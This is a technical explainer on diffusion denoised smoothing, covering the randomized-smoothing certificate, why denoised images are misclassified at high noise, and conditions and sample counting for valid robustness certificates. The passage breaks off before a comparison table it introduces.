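# Improving diffusion denoised smoothing with multi-step denoising, voting, local smoothing and fine-tuning

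## The certificate and the one-step denoising procedure

Diffusion denoised smoothing is a method for proving that an image classifier will not change its answer when someone alters the image slightly. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (the kind of neural network behind many image generators), labels each cleaned copy with an ordinary classifier and returns the most frequent label. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the alteration that the answer provably withstands. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced the present form of the method, which uses only pretrained models. It does very well against small alterations. Larger ones require more noise, and at high noise the cleaned images are blurred or show the wrong object. Other researchers have since tried to fix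 this by running the denoiser in several steps and taking a vote, adding a second, smaller round of noise after denoising, retraining the classifier on denoised images, or adapting the procedure to each image.

### Randomized smoothing

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a classifier return a wrong label. Many defences that worked against the attacks known at the time later failed against stronger ones, so researchers began to look for classifiers whose stability they could prove.

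The proof measures the size of a change to an image by its ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with values running from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, a hundred pixels by 25 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8.

Randomized smoothing is the technique that supplies the proof, and its standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from a base classifier, which is any procedure that takes one noisy image and returns one label. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noise level, lands on the input:

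g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the base classifier gives the top label with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker shifts the image by a vector δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. We know only the probability p that the base classifier returns the top label in the original cloud, so we consider, among all classifiers with that probability, the one that returns the top label least often in the shifted cloud. By a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, this classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning the top label falls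 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The formula is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just outside the certified radius. The theorem also places no conditions on the base classifier, which may be a network of any size, a pipeline of several models, or a randomized procedure.

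### How to certify one image

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (they use 100), run each through the base classifier and note the most frequent label.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies, the outer samples, and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability, at confidence 1 − α. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution, with α = 0.001.
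4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the first batch was used to pick the label, and a count from that batch would tend to overestimate the label's probability. A wrong pick in step 1 does little harm, because a label whose true probability is below one half will almost always lead to an abstention. In step 3, the `proportion_confint` function in the Python library statsmodels returns a two-sided interval, so it needs `alpha=2*alpha` to give the one-sided bound.

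Take N = 10,000 and α = 0.001. The radii below follow from the formulas above.

| Votes for the top label | Lower bound p | Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 9,990 | 0.9976 | 2.82σ | 0.70 | 1.41 | 2.82 |
| 9,900 | 0.9865 | 2.21σ | 0.55 | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| 9,000 | 0.890 | 1.23σ | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| under about 5,160 | 0.5 or less | abstain | – | – | – |

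The first row is an upper limit on the certified radius. Even 10,000 unanimous votes cannot rule out a small probability of some other label. A label with true probability p wins all N votes with probability pᴺ, so a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of α^(1/N) on p, and the radius can never exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). Ten times as many samples raise this limit only from 3.20σ to 3.81σ, and a hundred times as many raise it to about 4.35σ, while doubling σ doubles it. A radius of 2 cannot be certified at σ = 0.5 with any sampling budget that people normally use, so certifying large radii requires high noise.

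Noise lowers accuracy, however. Results in this field are usually reported as certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each σ on noisy images from ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 57% at radius 0 and 37% at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0 it was 44% and 33%, but this classifier still reached 12% at radius 3.0, where the σ = 0.5 classifier certified nothing.

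The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so for any one image there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius within which the label can change. Cohen and colleagues calculated the resulting correction for a whole test set and found it negligible at such a small α. The guarantee also concerns the ideal smoothed classifier, whose exact output cannot be observed, and a deployed system estimates that output from far fewer copies than certification uses. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of images, while a certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius may still be able to make such a system abstain more often by moving the image to a point where the vote is close.

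### Denoised smoothing

The theorem applies to any base classifier, but it certifies only those that label noisy images consistently. An off-the-shelf classifier does not, because it was trained on clean photographs, not ones with heavy Gaussian noise. On a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a length of about 194, while the radius being certified is at most 1.6. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied randomized smoothing directly to a pretrained ImageNet network and certified 4% of images at radius 0.5.

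Retraining on noisy images solves the problem but requires a new classifier for every σ. Salman and colleagues instead kept the existing classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier, which denoises the noisy copy and then labels the result. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate carries over unchanged. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of known strength, which the defender added. It does not have to find or remove the attacker's perturbation, a hard problem on which earlier defences of this type had failed.

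Their denoisers raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when they treated the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser against substitute networks. The classifier that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noise reached 52% in the same comparison. The gap was wider at radius 1.0, where the denoiser approach certified 14% and the noise-trained classifier 39%.

Salman and colleagues also had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. They found that a denoiser trained only to minimise the squared error against the clean image gave lower certified accuracy than one tuned further so that the classifier would keep its original label, even though the second left odd artefacts in the images. Certification depends on a stable, correct label, so how good the denoised image looks matters only insofar as it affects that label.

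### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise at every strength, from barely visible to total, which makes them natural candidates for this job. The training procedure, called the forward process, takes a clean image x and a timestep t and produces

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

The number ᾱ_t comes from a fixed schedule and shrinks as t grows, so x_t contains less of the image and more noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise ε.

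Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise, but it does not fade the image: its noisy copy is x + σε. To turn one form into the other, Carlini and colleagues multiply the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t, which gives √ᾱ_t · x + √ᾱ_t · σε. This has the form that the diffusion model knows if the two noise terms have equal variance, that is, if

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t

For a given σ, the defender finds the timestep t* at which the schedule satisfies this equation. Some schedules have a closed formula for t*. For the others, a one-dimensional search always works because ᾱ_t decreases with t. Rounding t* to a whole number may make the denoiser slightly worse, but it does not affect the certificate, which depends on the noise the defender actually added.

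The pixel scale needs care. Certified radii refer to pixels between 0 and 1, while diffusion models normally train on pixels between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide. Stretching the image stretches the noise too, so the σ in the matching equation must be twice the σ of the certificate. The numbers come out neatly:

| σ on the 0–1 scale | σ on the −1 to 1 scale | ᾱ at the matching timestep | Scaling factor √ᾱ |
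|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.447 |

One can also run the whole computation on the wider scale and halve the radius at the end, as Carlini and colleagues describe. Forgetting to double σ when looking up the timestep sets the denoiser for too little noise, which weakens the certificate but leaves it valid. Forgetting to halve a radius from the wider scale is worse, because the reported radius is then twice what the proof supports. The sampling cap can be used to check published figures. With 10,000 copies, a paper that reports any certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25 must be using the 0–1 scale for σ, because the same σ on the wider scale could not certify a radius above 0.4.

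The last step recovers the clean image. Write ε̂ for the model's prediction of the noise in x_t*. Solving the forward equation for x gives the estimate

x̂ = (x_t* − √(1 − ᾱ_t*) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t*

After the scaling factors cancel, this amounts to subtracting σ · ε̂ from the noisy copy, with σ on the wider scale. The classifier then labels x̂. This is called one-step denoising because it calls the diffusion model only once for each noisy copy. Image generators instead remove a little noise, add back a slightly smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeat the cycle hundreds of times. Each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies, so making one call per copy instead of several hundred saves a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues also found that their classifiers were more accurate on one-step images than on images from the full process.

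A diffusion model can denoise better than a model trained only at the target noise level, because training at other noise levels helps. Carlini and colleagues trained seven models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and varied only the range of noise used in training. At σ = 0.5, an off-the-shelf classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the images denoised by a model trained only at σ = 0.5, 68.1% with a model trained at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 72.3% with a model trained on the usual full range. At σ = 1.0, the corresponding figures were 35.5%, 43.0% and 44.8%. The model trained on the full range also works at every σ without retraining.

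### What off-the-shelf parts certified in 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues joined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters to BEiT, an image classifier of 305 million parameters that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. They trained neither. They certified 1,000 test images with 10,000 noisy copies each and obtained the following certified accuracies, in per cent:

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
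|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The paper became known for its 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The best earlier result by any method was 57%, and the best with a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier was 41%, from 2021 work by Lee that had already tried a diffusion-type model. Later methods have passed some of the paper's 2022 results: *DiffSmooth* (2023) reports 53.0% at radius 1.5, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims new best results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 test images, a certified accuracy near 71% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

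Part of the lead came from the classifier. BEiT is far stronger than the ResNet-50 used in the earlier denoising work, and it was trained on extra data. To separate the classifier's contribution from the diffusion model's, Carlini and colleagues replaced their large pretrained classifier on CIFAR-10 with a standard network trained only on CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 dropped from 63.0% to 55.7%, still well above the 41% of Salman and colleagues. The diffusion model therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, though the two classifiers were not identical.

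The advantage disappears at larger radii. The paper's introduction claims better results on ImageNet than any earlier certified defence up to radius 2, but in its own comparison DRT, which trains an ensemble of classifiers on noise, is slightly ahead at radius 1.5 (39.8% against 38.1%) and radius 2.0 (30.4% against 29.5%). At radius 3.0, DRT certifies 23.4% and diffusion denoised smoothing certifies 13.1%.

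Certified accuracy falls for two reasons. Along any row of the table, σ is fixed and a larger radius requires a more lopsided vote. The base classifier also does worse on noisier copies, which can be seen by comparing entries where the radius is exactly twice σ. Certified accuracy is 71.1% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 54.3% at radius 1.0 (σ = 0.5) and 29.5% at radius 2.0 (σ = 1.0). All three entries need the same lower bound, p = 0.977, which allows about 180 wrong votes in 10,000, so the whole drop between them comes from the base classifier.

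The number of samples also limits the accuracy at radius 3.0. That radius is close to the cap of 3.2, and an image qualifies only if at most three of its 10,000 noisy copies receive another label. With 100,000 copies, about 100 could receive another label, a share three times as large, so more samples would recover some images there. They would not raise the 60.0% at radius zero, where a bare majority is enough. At σ = 1.0, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full distance from black to white, and the smoothed classifier mislabels or abstains on 40% of the images even at radius zero, although BEiT alone mislabels only 11.4% of clean images.

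## Why denoised images are misclassified at high noise

At high noise, a denoised image can be misclassified for three reasons. The noise may have erased the details that distinguish the object's class from similar classes. The denoiser may return an average of several possible images, which is blurry and unlike anything in the classifier's training data. It may also return a sharp image of the wrong object, which researchers call a hallucination. A remedy for one problem may not help with another. For instance, training the classifier on blurred images helps it with blur, but no training can recover information that the noise removed.

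The three are easier to tell apart if we consider which clean images could have produced a given noisy copy and how probable each one is.

### The clean images behind a noisy copy

Write y = x + σε for the noisy copy. Many clean images could have led to the same y, and Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of each:

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The factor p(x) is the data density, or how common images like x are among real photographs. The Gaussian factor measures how likely noise of strength σ is to turn x into y, and it shrinks as the distance between them grows. Summing p(x | y) over all images of a class gives the probability of that class given the noisy copy y. No method that starts from y can be more accurate, on average, than choosing the most probable class.

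*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a diffusion model's full reverse process draws its images from this distribution when it starts from the rescaled noisy copy at the timestep that matches σ. Under mild conditions, mainly a smooth data density with finite variance, the process that adds noise and the exact process that removes it have the same joint distribution. The probability of arriving at x from y is therefore the probability that y came from x, which Bayes' rule gives from the data density and the noise density. A trained network only approximates the exact reverse process, but the approximation improves as its training loss falls.

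Given y, the formula assigns zero probability to any image with zero data density, so a perfect draw always looks like a real photograph, the kind of image an off-the-shelf classifier was trained on. However, it may not look like the original image.

The effect of σ is easiest to see with only two candidates, the original x₀ and an image x₁ of another class at distance d from it. When y really came from x₀, the logarithm of the odds in favour of x₀ is

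log [p(x₀) / p(x₁)] + d² / 2σ² + (d/σ) · z, with z ~ N(0, 1)

If the two images are equally common, the wrong one comes out ahead with probability Φ(−d/2σ). Two unrelated photographs usually lie so far apart that noise at σ = 1.0 almost never confuses them. The trouble comes from images that agree everywhere except in the detail that decides the class. Suppose that two breeds of dog differ only in a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, by 0.05 in every colour value. Then d is 0.05 × √1200, or about 1.73, and the wrong breed comes out ahead this often:

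| σ | Both images equally common | Wrong image ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 68% |

The right-hand column matters most at high noise, because as σ grows the noisy copy carries less evidence about the patch and the data density counts for more. Even a perfect denoiser then turns a rare breed into a common one. Real images have far more than two candidates, so the percentages are only illustrative. The direction of this effect agrees with Xiao and colleagues' analysis, in which a class withstands larger changes when its images are common and far from those of other classes.

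### The mean and the sample

One-step denoising approximates the mean of this distribution rather than sampling from it, because training minimises squared error. If a quantity is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, a value that never occurs. For images, the best guess is the average of all the candidate clean images, weighted by probability.

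*DiffSmooth* contains a theorem that the distance between the one-step output and the conditional mean is at most a constant times the network's loss on that noisy copy. This bound is loose at high noise because, when many clean images fit the same noisy copy, even a perfect network cannot predict the noise exactly, so its loss stays well above zero. A network that reached the minimum training loss would still return the conditional mean exactly.

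Multi-step denoising adds fresh noise along the way and returns something close to a single random draw. Xiao and colleagues note that its output varies from run to run, whereas one-step denoising always gives the same output for a given noisy copy.

Suppose that, given a noisy photograph of a cat, there is a 55% probability that the original showed a cat and a 45% probability that it showed a fox. A perfect multi-step denoiser returns a clear cat 55% of the time and a clear fox 45% of the time, so even a classifier that never errs on clear images is wrong 45% of the time. If every noisy copy of the photograph were like this one, the base classifier would return "cat" with probability 0.55, and the certified radius would be at most 0.13σ. A base classifier that always chose the likelier class would return "cat" for every copy and reach 3.20σ, the maximum with 10,000 copies. Most of the radius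 is lost because only one random denoised image is drawn for each copy, which is the reason for taking an inner vote over several.

The classifier's label for the mean is harder to predict. In the simplest case, there is one candidate cat and one candidate fox, and the mean is an overlay of the cat at 55% strength and the fox at 45%. The classifier may well label it "cat". If so, it does this every time for this copy, and the mean does better than the random draw. But the classifier never trained on overlaid images, so it could also choose "fox" or some third class that happens to have soft outlines.

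Now suppose the cat's 55% is spread over eleven poses at 5% each, while the fox's 45% is on a single pose. In the average, the fox is nine times as strong as any one cat, so the classifier will probably label the picture "fox", even though a cat is more likely. If it does, one-step denoising is wrong every time for this copy, while a random draw is right 55% of the time.

*DiffSmooth* argues that the mean keeps the original image's label if the original lies in a region of high enough data density. That is plausible at low noise, where nearly all the probability is on slight variations of one photograph. At σ = 1.0 the probability can spread over several classes, and the mean over a cat region and a fox region may not lie in either.

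### One step against the full reverse process

Carlini and colleagues added noise to ImageNet photographs at σ = 1.0, denoised them both with a single step and with the full reverse process, and recorded BEiT's label for each result. The one-step images were mostly faithful but blurry. The full process gave sharper, more realistic images, but it often invented the detail, so the picture no longer showed the original object. The evidence is a set of example pictures, some with several random seeds. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the full random process, so it does not establish how often this happens.

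Their explanation is that the noisy copy at the start of the reverse process already contains all the information the denoiser will ever have about the original. Each further step adds fresh Gaussian noise, which can only destroy some of that information. The denoiser then has to fill in what is missing, and so does part of the classifier's job.

The last point fits the example of the cat and the fox, where a random draw inside the denoiser determines the label before the classifier runs. The argument about information is weaker than it seems, because one-step denoising cannot add information either. On that argument alone, it would be best to skip the denoiser and classify the noisy copy directly. But an off-the-shelf classifier does very badly on such copies, so the information must also be in a form that the classifier can use.

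Another experiment in the same paper supports this. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler, developed by Karras and colleagues, which removes the noise over 18 steps and 35 calls to the network without adding any fresh noise. The table shows the percentage of denoised CIFAR-10 images that each off-the-shelf classifier labelled correctly, averaged over five runs:

| σ | Wide-ResNet, one step | Wide-ResNet, deterministic sampler | ViT, one step | ViT, deterministic sampler |
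|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 35.8 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 54.0 |

The Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, while the ViT also trained on a much larger collection of images. The Wide-ResNet scores 95.2% on clean images and the ViT 97.9%, but the gap grows to 15 points on one-step images at σ = 1.0. On at least 15% of the one-step images, the ViT is right and the Wide-ResNet is wrong, so the noise had not destroyed the class in those images and the Wide-ResNet failed because of the blur. Researchers call this mismatch between denoised and clean images covariate shift, the term used in the title of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*.

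With the deterministic sampler, the gap between the classifiers almost disappears, and both score about 54% at σ = 1.0 and about 73% at σ = 0.5. Because two such different networks score about the same, most of the remaining errors probably have little to do with the classifier. Either the noise destroyed the class information or the denoiser produced an image of another class. This evidence comes from two networks on one small dataset, however, and ImageNet may behave differently because it has a thousand classes, many of them nearly identical.

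So taking many steps does no harm in itself. Fresh randomness is a more likely cause, and Xiao and colleagues found some evidence for it on ImageNet. When they classified a single multi-step output per noisy copy, without a vote, certified accuracy fell as they used more steps. They guess that extra steps add randomness, which makes the output more likely to land in a region with the wrong label. The account above predicts the same thing, since using more steps moves the output away from the mean and closer to a true random draw.

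### Wrong-class images from a single step

One-step denoising can blur an image, but it can also hallucinate content, as the full process does. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows ImageNet photographs that lost their original content after noising and denoising at σ = 1.00, along with further examples from CIFAR-10. Jang, Kim and colleagues made all of these images with Carlini and colleagues' one-step procedure.

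The conditional distribution explains how that can happen. If the noisy copy leaves 90% of the probability on another class, the average of the candidates shows that other class fairly clearly. The single fox among eleven ghostly cats can lead to the same result in a subtler way. Carlini and colleagues also suspected that hallucination caused the weak results of their one-step method at large radii, even though the one-step outputs in their example pictures are mostly faithful. The method could hallucinate on some photographs and stay faithful on others.

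It is harder to establish how many one-step images are hallucinations in this sense. Jang and colleagues count a denoised image as hallucinated whenever the off-the-shelf classifier labels it differently from the original. This rule is practical for selecting training images because a computer can apply it to millions of them, but it groups a blurred cat that the classifier cannot recognise with a clear picture of a fox. They note that before fine-tuning, the classifier often fails on denoised images because they differ from clean ones, so they regroup the images at every training step. The share of photographs whose denoised copies all receive the right label rises during training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00. Some of the supposed hallucinations were therefore probably recognisable all along, though the classifier may also have memorised some of its training images.

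*DiffSmooth* uses its first theorem to argue that the reverse process rarely produces images far from the original, which would make hallucinations rare, but the theorem does not rule out any output at σ = 1.0, where the wrong-class images appear. The theorem bounds, with high probability, the distance between the original image and the output. One of the terms summed in this bound is σ multiplied by slightly more than √D, where D is the number of colour values in the image. On the scale from −1 to 1, σ is 2, so this term alone exceeds 2√D, which is the distance between an all-black and an all-white image and the largest possible distance between two images.

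### The loss in tasks other than ImageNet classification

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured the damage on four tasks. They took DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, in three sizes, trained a small output module for each task, and then ran clean images through noising and denoising. These are the results for the largest version:

| Task and measure | Clean image | Low noise | High noise |
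|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions (%) | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision (%) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |

The study gives its noise levels as diffusion timesteps, 10 for low and 396 for high. On the linear schedule these models normally use, timestep 396 has an ᾱ of about 0.2, which matches σ = 1.0, and timestep 10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.02. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius at the lower σ could not exceed about 0.07, so the noise level that does no harm also provides almost no certified robustness.

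Denoising at high noise reduced classification accuracy by 14 to 15 points at all three network sizes. Larger networks started with higher accuracy but lost just as much, which suggests that a better classifier of the same kind will not remove this loss by itself. The measurements cannot separate the three causes, because the tasks' output modules were trained on clean images, so a drop could come from blur as easily as from lost information. In one example image, a boat disappears after denoising and the segmentation map comes out empty, which shows that either the denoiser or the noise before it removed the information.

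### Finding the cause for a given image

Anyone with the diffusion model and the classifier can test for the causes directly. This requires labelled images and a fair amount of computing, so it makes sense to start with a few dozen images that fail to certify.

1. Classify the clean image. If the label is wrong, set the image aside, because denoising is not the problem.
2. Add noise at the σ of the certificate and keep this noisy copy fixed.
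3. Denoise it in one step and record the classifier's label.
4. Denoise the same copy many times with multi-step denoising, using a new random seed each time, and record every label.
5. Repeat from step 2 with several new noisy copies, since one unlucky copy says little about the image.

Step 4 keeps the copy fixed so that any disagreement between labels comes from the denoiser's randomness. If the noise changed along with the seed, the disagreement could also come from the certificate's randomness.

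| One-step label | Multi-step labels | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Mostly right | The classifier cannot read the blurred mean | Training the classifier on denoised images, or classifying sharper ones |
| Right or wrong | True class leads, others have a sizeable share | The copy is ambiguous and single draws hallucinate | A vote over several draws |
| Right | Mostly wrong | The multi-step denoiser adds misleading detail | Keeping the single step |
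| Wrong | One wrong class leads | The noise erased the class, or the denoiser favours another | The extra test described below |
| Wrong | Many classes, none in the lead | The noise probably erased the class | A lower σ |

The second row requires many draws. With 40 draws, a class's share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a true class at 55% can easily appear to be losing. With 400 draws, the error falls to about 2.5 points. Inspecting some of the multi-step images would also help, because if they are full of artefacts, a wide scatter of labels may only mean that the classifier does not work on such images.

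When one wrong class leads, the denoised images alone cannot separate the two explanations, which call for different responses. A perfect denoiser would also return mostly foxes if fox really were the most likely class given the noisy copy. An extra test is to give the same noisy copies, without denoising, to a classifier trained on noisy images at this σ, such as those from Cohen and colleagues. If it usually finds the right class, the denoiser lost information that survived the noise, and a different diffusion model might do better. If it also fails, the noise may have erased the class, but this is weaker evidence because Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier is less accurate at σ = 1.0 than the diffusion method, so it will also miss classes that are still identifiable.

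## Checking that the guarantee survives the change

Most of the repairs change how a noisy copy gets its label, by making the denoiser random, taking a vote over several denoised images, adding a second round of noise or retraining the classifier. None of these changes needs a new proof, because Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for "any deterministic or random function". But the procedure still has to meet a few conditions, and it is easy to break one in code or to miscount the samples.

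### Why the base classifier may be random

For a class c and a noisy image z, let h(z) be the probability, over the base classifier's own randomness, that it returns c on z. If the classifier is deterministic, h(z) is 0 or 1. If it uses a random denoiser and returns "cat" on 55% of runs, h(z) = 0.55 for "cat". Denoising steps, inner votes and local noise all affect the certificate only through h.

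The proof then runs as follows:

1. The probability p that the base classifier returns c on a noisy copy of x is the average of h(x + ε) over the Gaussian noise ε.
2. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the probability becomes the average of h(x + δ + ε). The function h stays the same, because the base classifier receives only the noisy image and nothing else about where it came from.
3. Let r(z) be the density of the shifted cloud at z divided by the density of the original cloud. For two Gaussians with the same σ, r(z) = exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), so it rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not change at right angles to it.
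4. Draw a flat boundary perpendicular to δ so that a share p of the original cloud lies behind it. Call the region behind it S, and let t be the value of r on the boundary. Then r is at most t inside S and above t outside.
5. Compare the base classifier with a flat one that returns c exactly on S. Both return c with probability p in the original cloud, so whatever h loses inside S by being below 1, it regains outside S by being above 0. In the shifted cloud, the loss grows by a factor of at most t and the gain by more than t. The base classifier therefore returns c at least as often as the flat one.
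6. The flat classifier is therefore still the worst case, and the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), follows.

With μ for the density of the original cloud, step 5 reads

∫_outside h·r·μ − ∫_S (1 − h)·r·μ ≥ t · [∫_outside h·μ − ∫_S (1 − h)·μ] = 0

The left side is the difference between the two classifiers' probabilities in the shifted cloud. The inequality only requires h and 1 − h to be non-negative, so it holds for any h with values from 0 to 1.

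Two other groups later published a more general result, which Cohen and colleagues cite. If ĥ(x) is the average of h over the noise around x, then moving the image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) by at most d/σ. This limits how quickly the vote can weaken as an attacker moves the image away from the original.

The proof does not involve diffusion models, so the radius is still correct when a poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks it. Xiao and colleagues have a separate theorem about the region in which diffusion denoising keeps the right label, but it assumes an idealised denoiser that always returns the single most probable clean image. Finding the largest ball inside that region is also typically NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known. They take their published radii from randomized smoothing instead.

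### Conditions on the procedure

**The image may reach the base classifier only through its noisy copy.** Otherwise h would change with the image, and step 2 would fail. Clipping, rounding, rescaling or resizing the noisy copy does not affect the guarantee. This argument does not cover denoising that uses the original input again. If the program resizes the image before adding noise, the radius applies to changes in the resized image.

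A reused random seed can break this condition without anyone noticing. If the program resets its seed before denoising, the denoiser may draw the same ε that was used to make the noisy copy. Subtracting σε (or ε, if it already includes the factor σ) from the copy would then recover the original image exactly. The proof fails even if the denoiser never does this subtraction, because the noise it adds now depends on the noise in the copy.

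**Each outer sample needs fresh inner randomness.** Labelling each noisy copy is then an independent trial that succeeds with probability p, so the number of successes follows the binomial distribution that the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes. If all 10,000 copies share one draw of the inner noise, fixed in advance, the certificate is valid for a classifier that always uses that draw, but not for one that draws new noise for each prediction. Batch normalisation, a common network layer, can also make the copies affect each other, because in training mode it rescales each image using statistics from the whole batch. The network should therefore run in evaluation mode.

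**The samples used to select the class must be separate from those used to compute the bound.** If an image's votes split evenly between two classes, reusing the samples roughly doubles the chance of a false certificate, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because either class could get ahead by luck. Certifying an image under ten settings of K or σ′ and keeping the largest radius raises the chance of error to up to 1%. The reported radii would also belong to different classifiers for different images. Choosing the settings on other images and then certifying once avoids both problems.

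### Counting the trials

On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues use N = 10,000 outer samples and K = 40 inner votes. The classifier labels 400,000 denoised images, but the certificate is based on 10,000 trials because the 40 images denoised from one noisy copy share its noise. If that noise hides the detail needed to classify the image, all 40 labels are affected. The pseudocode of Xiao and colleagues correctly combines each set of 40 labels into one.

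The commonest mistake is to feed all 400,000 labels into the binomial bound. Let q be the probability that a single denoising gives the chosen label, and let ρ be the correlation between two labels from the same noisy copy. The share of that label in the pooled count has variance

q(1 − q)/(NK) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

while the binomial bound assumes that the factor in brackets is 1. Using a normal approximation, the error rates are:

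| Correlation ρ | Independent trials with the same variance | Chance that the bound exceeds q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 82,000 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 31% |

Even a weak correlation invalidates the 99.9% confidence. The pooled count also estimates the wrong quantity, because q describes a classifier that denoises once without voting.

A valid certificate can use every inner label. It takes the share of each noisy copy's labels that match the chosen class, and bounds the mean of these 10,000 shares with an inequality for averages, such as Hoeffding's. The certificate then applies to the classifier without the vote. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. It subtracts 0.019 from the mean, so even unanimous labels give a radius of only 2.08σ, compared with 3.20σ from the binomial bound on 10,000 votes.

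The cap on the radius can also reveal miscounting in published results, since counting 400,000 trials would raise it to 4.14σ. *DiffSmooth*, which classifies each denoised image under m small draws of local noise, reports an ImageNet experiment that keeps N × m at 10,000 and varies the split. It gives certified accuracy at radius 2.5 for N = 2,000 but leaves the entries blank for N = 1,000 and N = 500. The blanks are where correct counting would put them, because the largest possible radii at σ = 1.0 are 2.70, 2.46 and 2.21 respectively. If the paper had counted each local draw as a trial, the limit would have been 3.20 in all three cases.

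### More outer samples or an inner vote

Extra computation can go into more outer samples, which bring the lower bound closer to p, or into an inner vote, which changes p itself. At σ = 0.5, raising the lower bound from 0.90 to 0.97 increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.94. With 10,000 outer samples, the top label's count must rise from about 9,090 to about 9,750, so the vote has to remove nearly three quarters of the wrong labels.

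Here is one way that could happen. Suppose that on 97 of every 100 noisy copies a single denoising gives the right label 92.5% of the time. On the other three, some wrong class leads and the right label appears only 10% of the time. Overall, p is 0.90. A vote of 40 gives the right label on practically all of the 97 copies and on almost none of the other three, so p rises to 0.97. The table compares two ways to spend the same 400,000 denoisings, assuming that the counts match the true probabilities:

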